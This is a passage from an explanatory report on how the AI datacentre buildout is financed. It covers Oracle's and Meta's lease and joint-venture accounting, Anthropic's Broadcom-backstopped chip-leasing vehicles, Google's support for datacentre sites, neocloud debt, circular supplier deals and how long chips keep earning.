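S&P already includes uncommenced leases in its forecast of Oracle's debt. At the end of May, Oracle's borrowings were about 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or 5.7 times with the leases on its balance sheet. Those ratios imply earnings of roughly $29 billion, so adding another $160 billion of leases at once would raise the multiple to about 11. Yet S&P expects a multiple of only about 4.4 in the 2027 financial year, presumably because it expects the leases to start gradually while Oracle's earnings grow. The forecast depends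 heavily on earnings growing on schedule.

### Oracle's long leases and shorter customer contracts

Oracle rents buildings, fills them with chips and sells the computing to customers, generally on contracts shorter than its leases. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of August and expects about half of it to turn into sales within 36 months, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Oracle has warned that the length, renewal terms and pricing of its leases may not match those of its customer contracts.

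If the customers in those buildings all have five-year contracts and leave when they end, Oracle would still owe 12 years of rent. In the example above, that is $184 billion, with a present value of about $128 billion at that point. The yearly rent of $15.3 billion would equal 17% of the $90 billion of revenue Oracle forecasts for its 2027 financial year. Oracle would also need new customers, and probably new chips to attract them.

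Oracle bears this risk first. The landlord collects the same rent whether the datacentre is full or empty, and the landlord's lenders lose money only if Oracle stops paying or if the building is worth too little when the lease ends. Oracle says customers prepaid or supplied their own hardware for most of the $30 billion of AI contracts it added last quarter. That saves it from buying chips, but the building lease can still outlast the contract. Microsoft and Meta are less exposed because they can use spare space for their own products.

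The mismatch can also work in Oracle's favour, and so far it has, because Oracle can raise its prices when a customer's contract ends while the lease sets its rent. According to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of Oracle's September earnings call, Oracle renewed or resold all the GPUs whose contracts expired in the quarter to August, at 20% above the original price. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old, and about 98% of all Oracle's GPUs were in use.

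At least one large customer has since left. Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft let a 2023 contract lapse because Oracle's older Nvidia chips no longer met its requirements. Losing one customer matters little if Oracle can find another at a similar price, and its September results suggest that it can for now. But the renewals it reported came during a shortage of computing, and most of the leases have to bring in enough revenue to cover their cost into the 2040s.

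### Meta's ventures in Louisiana and Texas

Meta went beyond an ordinary lease for Hyperion, its largest campus, by moving the project into a joint venture in October 2025 and renting the campus back. The campus is in rural Louisiana and may eventually draw 5 GW. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. The venture pays for the buildings and their long-lived equipment, which are expected to cost about $27 billion.

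The outside investors raised most of their money by selling bonds through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for a single transaction. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below its rating for Meta itself, and they paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to invest24. The rating may seem high because Meta has committed to rent the campus for only four years, after which it can renew or leave.

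Meta's residual value guarantee explains the rating. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed sum, Meta must pay the venture the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed sum were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Bondholders can therefore expect either rent or a payment from Meta, as long as the cap is high enough.

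This arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet. Under the lease rules, Meta counts the renewal periods only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. At 6% interest, four years of level rent are worth 30% as much as 20 years of rent, so the liability is much smaller than it would be for a normal datacentre lease. Meta has to include only what it will probably owe under the guarantee, which may be nothing.

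The bonds stay off Meta's balance sheet for a different reason, which is that Meta does not consolidate the venture. A company must consolidate a venture of this type, reporting all its assets and debts as its own, if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's finances and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Meta has a lot to lose through its 20% stake and the guarantee, but it concluded that it does not have enough power over those activities to have to consolidate. That conclusion is open to question because Meta manages the construction and the property for the venture and is its only tenant.

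Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, the label for judgements that are especially hard to audit. Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal called the accounting aggressive. One objection is that Meta's reasons seem inconsistent, since it does not count the full 20 years of rent because it is not certain enough to stay, yet does not count the guarantee because it is not likely enough to leave.

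Under accounting rules, Meta can consistently hold that renewal is not reasonably certain and that a payment under the guarantee is not probable. Both would be true if the chance of renewal were 60%, for example. But Meta is unlikely to give up its largest campus after four years, and if it did, few other companies could use a site that big. Economically, the deal looks much more like long-term debt for Meta than a four-year rental.

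Meta has a similar 20% share in a Texas project. Fitzgerald expects the two projects to cost $41 billion, of which Meta will pay about $8 billion. If the Louisiana project still costs $27 billion, the Texas one costs about $14 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Meta's capital spending excludes the other investors' share of construction, about $33 billion.

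The ventures are much smaller than Meta's ordinary leases but have drawn more criticism. Meta has about $356 billion in leases that have not yet started, and these stay off its balance sheet under an undisputed accounting rule.

### Faster building and late landlords

Leases speed up the buildout because they let hyperscalers use other companies' sites, construction crews and borrowing as well as their own. According to Cleanview, QTS alone has 3.3 GW under construction, more than Microsoft. Blackstone's president said in October that the firm expected to sign 6 GW of new datacentre leases in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

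Long-term leases also let tenants reserve capacity years ahead. At Applied Digital's price, $1.3 trillion would rent about 36 GW of IT power for 18 years. The actual capacity is probably well below that, because the total includes Amazon's warehouses and may include leases that cover expensive chips as well as buildings. Even half of that, about 18 GW, would be a large addition to the world's current AI capacity of roughly 50 GW.

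But a tenant can't use leased capacity until the landlord finishes building it. Microsoft told investors in July to expect more than $50 billion of capital spending in the following quarter, but spent $45.2 billion. Hood said the shortfall came from late deliveries of third-party capacity, which also led to the $5 billion cut in Microsoft's plan for 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. Microsoft counts a finance lease as capital spending only once the lease starts, which is probably why a supplier's delay lowers Microsoft's reported spending.

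The late capacity was in "GPU-as-a-Service" contracts, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. In these contracts, a neocloud provides working chips as well as the building, so Microsoft has to wait for the chips, the power and the construction. One of its suppliers, IREN, has postponed its target of more than $4 billion in yearly AI cloud revenue to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

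The delayed $5 billion was small compared with Microsoft's total spending, and would pay for only about 0.1 GW at Foxconn's estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt. Azure's growth held up, and Hood expects spending to pick up as the late capacity arrives. The delay is better evidence that Microsoft depends on its suppliers than that those suppliers are slowing AI progress much now.

If a tenant had already bought its chips, a longer delay would leave racks idle at a cost of about $580 million a month for a gigawatt campus, by the earlier estimate. The landlord would lose about $170 million a month in rent at Applied Digital's price. The tenant would therefore lose more than three times as much as the landlord, which is responsible for finishing the building, unless the contract made the landlord pay for delays or the tenant could install the chips elsewhere.

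## Borrowing to buy chips off the balance sheet

The tenant of a leased datacentre usually has to provide the chips, the most expensive part of a campus. Hyperscalers mostly buy theirs, but frontier labs have less money and often lease them. In the largest of these leases, the chips belong to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that borrows nearly the whole purchase price.

Anthropic arranged two deals of this kind in 2026, together worth almost $100 billion. Anthropic itself spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

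### How the vehicle works

An investment firm sets up the SPV and puts in a small amount of equity. Banks, insurers and credit funds lend the rest. The SPV buys the racks and leases them to a lab for a fixed term, such as five years. It uses the lab's rent to repay the loans with interest, and its owner keeps whatever remains.

The lenders depend on that rent, so the lab generally can't cancel the lease. If it stops paying, the lenders can recover money by having the SPV sell the racks or lease them to someone else. Senior lenders get their money back first, then junior lenders, then the owner. Junior lenders charge more interest because they take losses before senior lenders do.

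An SPV's lenders can focus on one lease and one set of racks, while lenders to the lab itself would have to judge the whole company. A separate company also makes it easier for a financially stronger firm to offer a backstop, a promise to cover some of the loss if the tenant stops paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that the firm can specify exactly when its support begins and the most it could owe.

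The SPV's debt stays off the lab's balance sheet unless the lab has to consolidate the SPV, which depends on the same test that Meta applied to its Louisiana venture. A lab that owns none of the SPV and only rents racks from it has a stronger case than Meta for leaving the debt out.

According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, the lab still has to record a liability for the lease, as it would for a building. If the rent repays the full price of the racks, that liability is about as large as the SPV's debt. Leasing chips therefore keeps much less off the balance sheet than Meta's four-year lease on a campus that could last for decades. The main gap is in timing, because the lab records nothing for racks until they arrive.

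### Anthropic's first chip deal

In June 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, committed to lend $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). The SPV is buying more than 1 GW of tensor processing units (TPUs) and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. TPUs are AI chips that Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom. The $34.5 billion is close to Foxconn's estimate of $32.4 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest racks.

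| Source of money | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 senior debt | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Banks |
| A2 senior debt | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Investors in asset-backed debt |
| B junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Investors willing to rely on Anthropic |
| Equity | about $0.8 billion | None | No | Apollo |

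The debt amounts and rates come from Epoch AI, and the equity figure comes from capefearadvisors. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* adds that the junior lenders paid 98 or 99 cents for each dollar of debt, so they will earn slightly more than 8.5%.

If US government bonds yield 4%, the average rate on the debt is about 6%, and interest on the full amount is $2.1 billion a year. Repaying all of it in five equal yearly payments would cost about $8.2 billion each. Anthropic could afford that at its current size. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

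Anthropic's rent seems to cover the full price of the racks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic owes about $161.2 billion of rent on its Broadcom leases, excluding interest. One newer lease accounts for $125.2 billion of that, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The remaining $36 billion is close to the $35.3 billion of debt and equity in the first SPV. If the $36 billion is the rent on that SPV's racks, the lenders can be repaid even if the chips are worthless after five years, as long as Anthropic keeps paying.

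The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, averaging $2.2 billion each, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects the releases to take a little more than a year and to reach about $24 billion by summer 2027. Releasing the money in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment the lenders could sell after a default. It also saves the SPV from paying full interest on money it can't use yet. But the lenders have to keep cash available before it earns the full rate, and The Paypers reports that some investors turned the deal down for this reason.

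The chip deal is a weaker test of whether investors will lend against a lab's future growth than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI considers the financing a good test because Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced its buildout in November 2025. But by the time the chip deal closed, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and it had just raised $65 billion from shareholders. On the other hand, The Paypers reports that Anthropic shareholders who took part in the deal got no early look at the company's accounts.

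### If Anthropic stopped paying

Suppose the SPV has borrowed the full $34.5 billion, Anthropic defaults before repaying any of it, and the racks sell for half that amount, $17.25 billion. The senior lenders are owed $30 billion, so they take all the proceeds, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $12.75 billion. The junior lenders get nothing from the sale, and Apollo loses its equity.

The same rules give very different results at other prices:

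| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders get from the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.5 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $32 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| $17.25 billion | $17.25 billion | $12.75 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | $0 |

The junior lenders lose everything if the racks sell for 13% less than the debt, which could easily happen in a forced sale of used equipment after a default. To lend at 8.5% interest, they must be relying mostly on Anthropic's ability to pay and very little on the racks' resale value.

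Broadcom's payment is capped at $29 billion, $1 billion less than the senior debt. The difference probably matters little. Anthropic will start paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive, so the outstanding senior debt may never reach $30 billion. Even if it did, the senior lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion, or if Broadcom failed too.

Broadcom can take over the lease rather than let the racks go at a low price. It would then pay the rent while it looked for another user. That would make sense if Anthropic had failed for reasons specific to it and other labs still wanted the chips.

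The risk also falls quite quickly, so a default would be most dangerous in the first two or three years. With five equal yearly payments, the debt would drop to about $15 billion after three years, and selling the racks for half their original price would then repay everyone.

### What the backstop saves

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the junior lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of the backstop to investors, because the A2 lenders also get paid first and would have charged less even without the backstop.

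The backstop may be worth more than that to Anthropic, though. Investors lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% without it, but they might not have lent $34.5 billion at the same rate. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, which is one step below investment grade. Many insurers and banks can hold only a limited amount of debt rated that low, so Broadcom's promise probably increased the number of possible lenders as well as lowering the rate.

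### The second deal and the $42 billion loan

In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another SPV. It will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. In the first deal, senior debt was 87% of the debt.

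Broadcom's promise is slightly different in this deal. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune, Broadcom will cover the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, which implies that the amount outstanding will peak at about $60 billion. If Anthropic defaulted at that peak and the equipment sold for half the amount outstanding, or $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion. The deal is much larger than the one in the first example, but Broadcom would pay only slightly more because other investors bear more of the loss.

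The second SPV will probably finance about half of Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease, and the rest still needs financing. If the lease covers the 3.5 GW of TPU capacity that Broadcom agreed in April to supply from 2027, the rent is about $36 billion per gigawatt before interest, the same as in the first deal.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract, under which Anthropic would hand over notes (IOUs) each quarter in place of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain conditions. The interest is added to the loan every quarter rather than paid as it falls due, so $1 billion would grow to $1.56 billion in five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

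UA.News reports that the higher rate depends on revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then convert notes into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom would get about 18% more shares for its money than a buyer paying the market price. The loan therefore costs Anthropic and its other shareholders the most when Anthropic's business is doing badly.

The loan might not be available in a crisis. Anthropic has warned investors that certain defaults could make much of its rent due immediately and limit its use of the loan, according to Business Standard. For now it has little reason to borrow at 9%. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines at the end of September, and it didn't expect to issue any notes before selling shares to the public.

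### Why Broadcom takes the risk

Backstops help Broadcom sell chips to a customer that could not easily pay for them upfront. Broadcom forecasts about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, and expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also helps finance some of its own large customers.

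Broadcom's profit on the chips may well exceed its loss in a moderately bad default. In the quarter to early May 2026, its chip division reported an operating profit of 62% of revenue, before share-based pay and some other costs. Its margin on the racks is probably lower, because they contain many parts that Broadcom buys from other companies. But even at half that 62% margin, it would earn about $20 billion on $63 billion of equipment, compared with a $13.5 billion payment if the equipment sold for half.

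The two backstops limit Broadcom's losses to about $72 billion combined, more than the $66.7 billion of debt that Broadcom itself owed in May. That is also nearly seven times the cash its operations generated that quarter ($10.5 billion). The two limits are unlikely to apply in full at the same time, because Anthropic will be paying down the first lease while equipment arrives for the second.

More seriously, Broadcom would probably have to pay when its own business was also doing badly. A fall in demand for AI could leave Anthropic unable to pay, reduce what the racks sell for and cut Broadcom's sales, all at once. TPUs may be especially hard to lease again because fewer companies use them than use Nvidia's chips, as Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune. Broadcom has also promised to buy $128 billion of goods and services, mainly inventory, in its 2027 and 2028 financial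 years, and would still owe that money if a customer failed.

Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but has warned that the risk will grow if it does several of these deals in a short time. Broadcom clearly intends to do so, as it and its partners designed their financing platform to support more than 20 GW of computing capacity (Apollo, 2026). At the first deal's price, that would take almost $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share each time, its backstops would total nearly $600 billion, or about 14 years of operating cash flow at the rate it reported in May. Repayments would keep the amount outstanding at any one time well below that, but Broadcom will need faster growth, smaller backstops or help from other companies to reach its target.

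### What the accounts disclose

Broadcom described the first backstop in a short note on events after the end of the quarter, but not on its balance sheet. According to the note, Broadcom's exposure is limited to $29 billion, rises as racks arrive and falls as the customer pays, and Broadcom could take over the lease or sell the racks.

The note doesn't name Anthropic. It also doesn't estimate the chance of a default or the resale value of the racks, so investors can't calculate Broadcom's expected loss. That loss is almost certainly much less than the disclosed $29 billion, because accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover.

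capefearadvisors had to combine filings and announcements from Broadcom, Google, Apollo and Anthropic to reconstruct the deal, because no single company's accounts were enough to understand it. It found no breach of the rules, since each company disclosed its own part. Google, for example, includes its TPU contracts in its total cloud backlog without naming the customers.

### Google's support for the buildings

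Google helps finance the buildings that will house Anthropic's TPUs in much the same way as Broadcom helps finance the chips. Project companies at five sites have raised about $15.2 billion of debt to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. They will lease the buildings to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google will cover part of the loss. The power and debt figures in the table come from Epoch AI.

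| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
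| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Epoch AI usually estimates that everything except the IT hardware costs $14 million per megawatt. At that cost, debt would pay for about 60% of the first three sites and 95% of the other two, and the developers would have to cover the rest. Costs vary by site, so River Bend and Meridian Arc may simply be more expensive to build.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. They own the buildings and will rent them to Fluidstack for ten years, with two five-year extension options. Fluidstack starts paying for each building when TeraWulf delivers it. If Fluidstack later defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

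Repaying $3.2 billion over ten years at 7.75% would take about $470 million a year. If Fluidstack paid the same rent per megawatt as Applied Digital's tenant, the site would bring in about $760 million a year, which leaves a fair margin for running costs.

The interest rate is nevertheless two percentage points higher than on the A2 chip debt. One likely reason is that Google's promise for each building takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building, although TeraWulf has committed to fund its completion. Epoch AI also suggests that lenders are charging more because Google's support is limited.

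Google has reason to help because it sells more TPUs if Anthropic has somewhere to put them, and because it owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, according to Capacity. But if Anthropic failed, Google would be hurt as a supplier, a shareholder and a guarantor.

The chip and building deals also depend on each other. If a building is late, Anthropic may have nowhere to run some of its TPUs. If Anthropic leaves after its five-year chip lease, Fluidstack will still owe rent on Lake Mariner for several more years.

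### xAI's vehicle and CoreWeave's loans

Other companies have borrowed to buy chips without a supplier's guarantee. xAI, now SpaceXAI, leases Nvidia chips from a vehicle run by Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the plan was to raise up to $20 billion, about $12.5 billion of it debt and $7.5 billion equity, and to lease the chips to xAI for five years. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it had led $3.5 billion of financing towards a first purchase of $5.4 billion.

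Equity gives lenders much more protection in this design. If Apollo's $3.5 billion was all debt, equity paid for 35% of the equipment, compared with about 2% in Anthropic's first deal. Suppose xAI defaulted at the start and the chips sold for half their price, or $2.7 billion. The owners would lose all of their $1.9 billion, and the lenders would lose $0.8 billion, or 23% of their money. Anthropic's senior lenders would lose nothing in the same situation, but only because Broadcom would pay them.

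Nvidia supports the Valor vehicle as an investor. Bloomberg put its planned investment at up to $2 billion, which is the most Nvidia could lose on it. Broadcom risks far more on its first backstop, but it pays only if something goes wrong, whereas Nvidia provides its money at the start.

The neocloud CoreWeave owns its chips. Its subsidiaries borrow against both the chips and the contracts of the customers who will use them, drawing the money in stages as equipment arrives. CoreWeave controls these subsidiaries, so their debt appears on its balance sheet. If CoreWeave gets into trouble, lenders can look to the contracts as well as the chips for repayment, because a customer that still needs the computing can keep paying for it.

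The customer's credit therefore matters. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins argued, in sponsored content published by The Information, that investors will always have money for projects with contracts from investment-grade customers. Meta has promised Nebius, another neocloud, that it will buy any computing capacity in their deal that Nebius can't sell to others, which lets Nebius borrow on the strength of Meta's credit.

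Lenders have become more comfortable with chips as security. CoreWeave's first large loan of this type, for $2.3 billion in 2023, had an interest rate 9.62 percentage points above the benchmark. In July 2025 it borrowed $2.6 billion at four percentage points above the benchmark to supply OpenAI, which had no investment-grade rating. The total rate was about 8.3%, close to the 8.5% that Anthropic's junior lenders charged a year later.

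## What happens if demand or chip values fall

These loans and leases depend on a few companies paying rent for years, and in autumn 2026 investors began to doubt some of those companies. The yield on CoreWeave's five-year bonds rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026). The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60% chance of one within five years. That price includes a premium for taking on the risk, so the real chance was probably lower.

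The evidence on demand is mixed. AI spending by customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, has been flat since July. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports sharply rising use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. Use can rise while spending stays flat because the price of a given amount of AI work keeps falling.

### From a lab's shortfall to fewer new sites

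Suppose a neocloud rents a 1 GW building at Applied Digital's price of $2 billion a year. It fills the building with $32.4 billion of racks, Foxconn's figure, and pays for them with five-year loans at 8.5%. Each year it owes $8.2 billion on the racks, $2 billion in rent and $1.3 billion for electricity, or $11.5 billion in total. A frontier lab has agreed to pay it $13 billion a year for the computing. If the lab's business disappoints, the trouble could spread like this:

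1. The lab's revenue falls short of its plan. It stops signing new contracts and uses its savings to keep paying for the old ones.
2. As the savings run down, the lab asks for a lower price. If the neocloud agrees to a 20% cut, its income drops to $10.4 billion and it loses $1.1 billion a year.
3. If the lab stops paying altogether, the neocloud saves the electricity but still owes $10.2 billion a year to its lenders and landlord.
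4. The neocloud looks for another customer, who would have to pay at least 88% of the original price for it to break even.
5. If it can't find one, the lenders and the landlord call on any guarantors, and the lenders may sell the racks.
6. Lenders charge more for the next project or turn it down.

New construction slows as soon as the lab stops signing contracts. Developers generally need a tenant's signature before they can borrow, so fewer signatures mean fewer new sites, even if nobody misses a payment. Most sites already under construction would still open, because lenders have committed the money and the tenant will owe rent. Large campuses take 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW, so computing supply would keep growing for a year or more after new projects stopped.

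A hyperscaler could set off the same slowdown by cutting its spending plans. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) argues that such a cut could lower the value of several apparently separate investments at once and make lenders less willing to fund new projects. In a small example of this link, S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, a warning of a possible downgrade, and did the same for the vehicles that financed Meta's Louisiana and Texas campuses.

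Higher interest rates alone would do less damage than lenders refusing to lend. If the interest rate were 15% instead of 10%, the yearly payment on $32.4 billion of racks would rise by 13%, from $8.5 billion to $9.7 billion. If computing were scarce, a neocloud might pass that increase on to its customers. But few lenders will offer a large new loan to a company they think may well default, and CoreWeave already spends a quarter of its revenue on interest.

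By October, lenders had become choosier. The extra interest that investors demanded on risky AI debt had risen by more than 50% in six months, according to Barclays figures in The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Some of the $38 billion of debt for Oracle sites in Texas and Wisconsin was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar or less, and some of the $18 billion for a site in New Mexico was trading at about 80 cents. Investors who can buy old loans at these discounts will want a similar return on new ones.

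Late permits and power explain at least part of those discounts, so they are weak evidence of falling demand. But they do show that Oracle may have to pay for a site it can't use. In New Mexico, Oracle may invoke force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company when events are outside its control. The newspaper Al Bayan reports that Oracle could still owe the site's financiers their interest and expected return for up to three years.

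Stronger borrowers could still raise money. Meta and Alphabet paid only modestly more on recent debt, and Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion to buy GPUs. Neoclouds look likely to slow down first. The ten publicly listed neoclouds owe a combined $100 billion, three times their yearly revenue, and only two make a profit.

Shared customers would make the losses worse, but most of the damage would come from the original shortfall. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School and Zijin Su modelled a period of low productivity with and without missed payments spreading among key companies. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* reports that private losses were about 30% lower when missed payments did not spread.

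### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $67 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year by February 2026, according to Epoch AI. Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn now.

Oracle is especially exposed to OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. If that contract still stands in full, it makes up about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted revenue. It would cost OpenAI an average of $60 billion a year, more than twice its annualised revenue in February. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted revenue, but Microsoft has much more income from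 other customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their plans in opposite directions. In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The shorter period explains some of the difference, but the new plan was still more cautious. Anthropic has expanded from a $50 billion plan in November 2025 to $895.4 billion of datacentre commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can probably meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast.

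Lenders often rely on a hyperscaler, rather than the lab itself, to repay them. Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*, says neither lab is generally as creditworthy as the hyperscalers. If a lab failed, a hyperscaler with large profits elsewhere could absorb much of the loss before its lenders lost anything, though Oracle has less room to do so.

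CoreWeave depended on Microsoft for about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue. Microsoft is much less likely than an AI lab to miss payments, but it can leave when its contracts end, and one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

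That promise is one of many ways suppliers support their customers. In a typical "circular" deal, a chipmaker or cloud company buys shares in an AI company, which commits to buy chips or computing from its new shareholder. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

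Critics argue that these deals inflate demand. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer and the customer spends it all on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales that it funded. The sales may also raise its share price, which makes the next investment easier.

By the IMF's totals, even if the AI companies spent all the equity on their investors' products, it would cover only 21% of the promised revenue. Adding the debt brings the share to 68%, but the borrowers must repay that debt. Most of the money therefore has to come from people and businesses that use AI, or from new investors.

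Epoch AI argues that the support funds real use, since the lab gets computing that it can sell. Anthropic's sevenfold revenue growth in less than a year is strong evidence for this, as is Oracle's report that about 98% of its GPUs were in use. Both would be hard to explain if suppliers were mostly paying for chips that nobody needed.

The deals are risky even when demand is real. A supplier that invests in its customer can lose its investment and its future sales at the same time, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk". *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies receiving the money carry about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of companies hold most of the financing and revenue promises.

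Debt guarantees add to this risk. Nvidia has backed as much as $300 billion of debt that customers used to buy its chips, according to Hindustan Times. That is more than two and a half times its latest quarterly revenue.

### How long chips keep earning

The lenders' losses in a default would depend largely on what used chips are worth. The hyperscalers disagree about how long chips last, and Alphabet's estimate of six years is at the long end. In January 2025, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which cut its depreciation that year by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

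Amazon went the other way in the same month, cutting the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving faster (Dubach, 2026, *AI Capex Arms Race*). It expected the change to lower its 2025 operating income by $700 million, and had already taken a $920 million charge for retiring some equipment early.

The investor Michael Burry thinks these depreciation periods are still much too long. He estimates that hyperscalers will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate their profits by more than 20%. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year instead of every two. Blackwell succeeded Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once Blackwell was shipping.

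The best argument for a short chip life is that newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If AI hardware becomes 40% more energy efficient each year, a new chip does 3.8 times as much work per watt as one that is four years old. An owner with a fixed power supply could then have reason to replace old chips that still work and earn more than their running costs, because doing so would almost quadruple the site's computing. This is only an option if the owner can get and afford new chips.

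A four-year life for IT equipment would be expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a campus with 1 GW of site power costs about $41 billion, including about $28 billion for IT equipment. The table shows those costs spread over the life of the assets at 8% interest, assuming 20 years for everything except IT equipment.

| Part | Yearly cost if IT lasts six years | Yearly cost if IT lasts four years |
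|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $6.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Building and power equipment | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Whole campus | $7.4 billion | $9.8 billion |

The campus therefore costs about a third more each year. FactSet expects the hyperscalers together to buy $380 billion of processors and servers in 2026. Depreciating that equipment over four years instead of six would raise the annual expense from $63 billion to $95 billion, an increase of $32 billion from a single year's purchases. Burry's estimate averages $59 billion a year, so it is plausible if the chips wear out or become uncompetitive that quickly.

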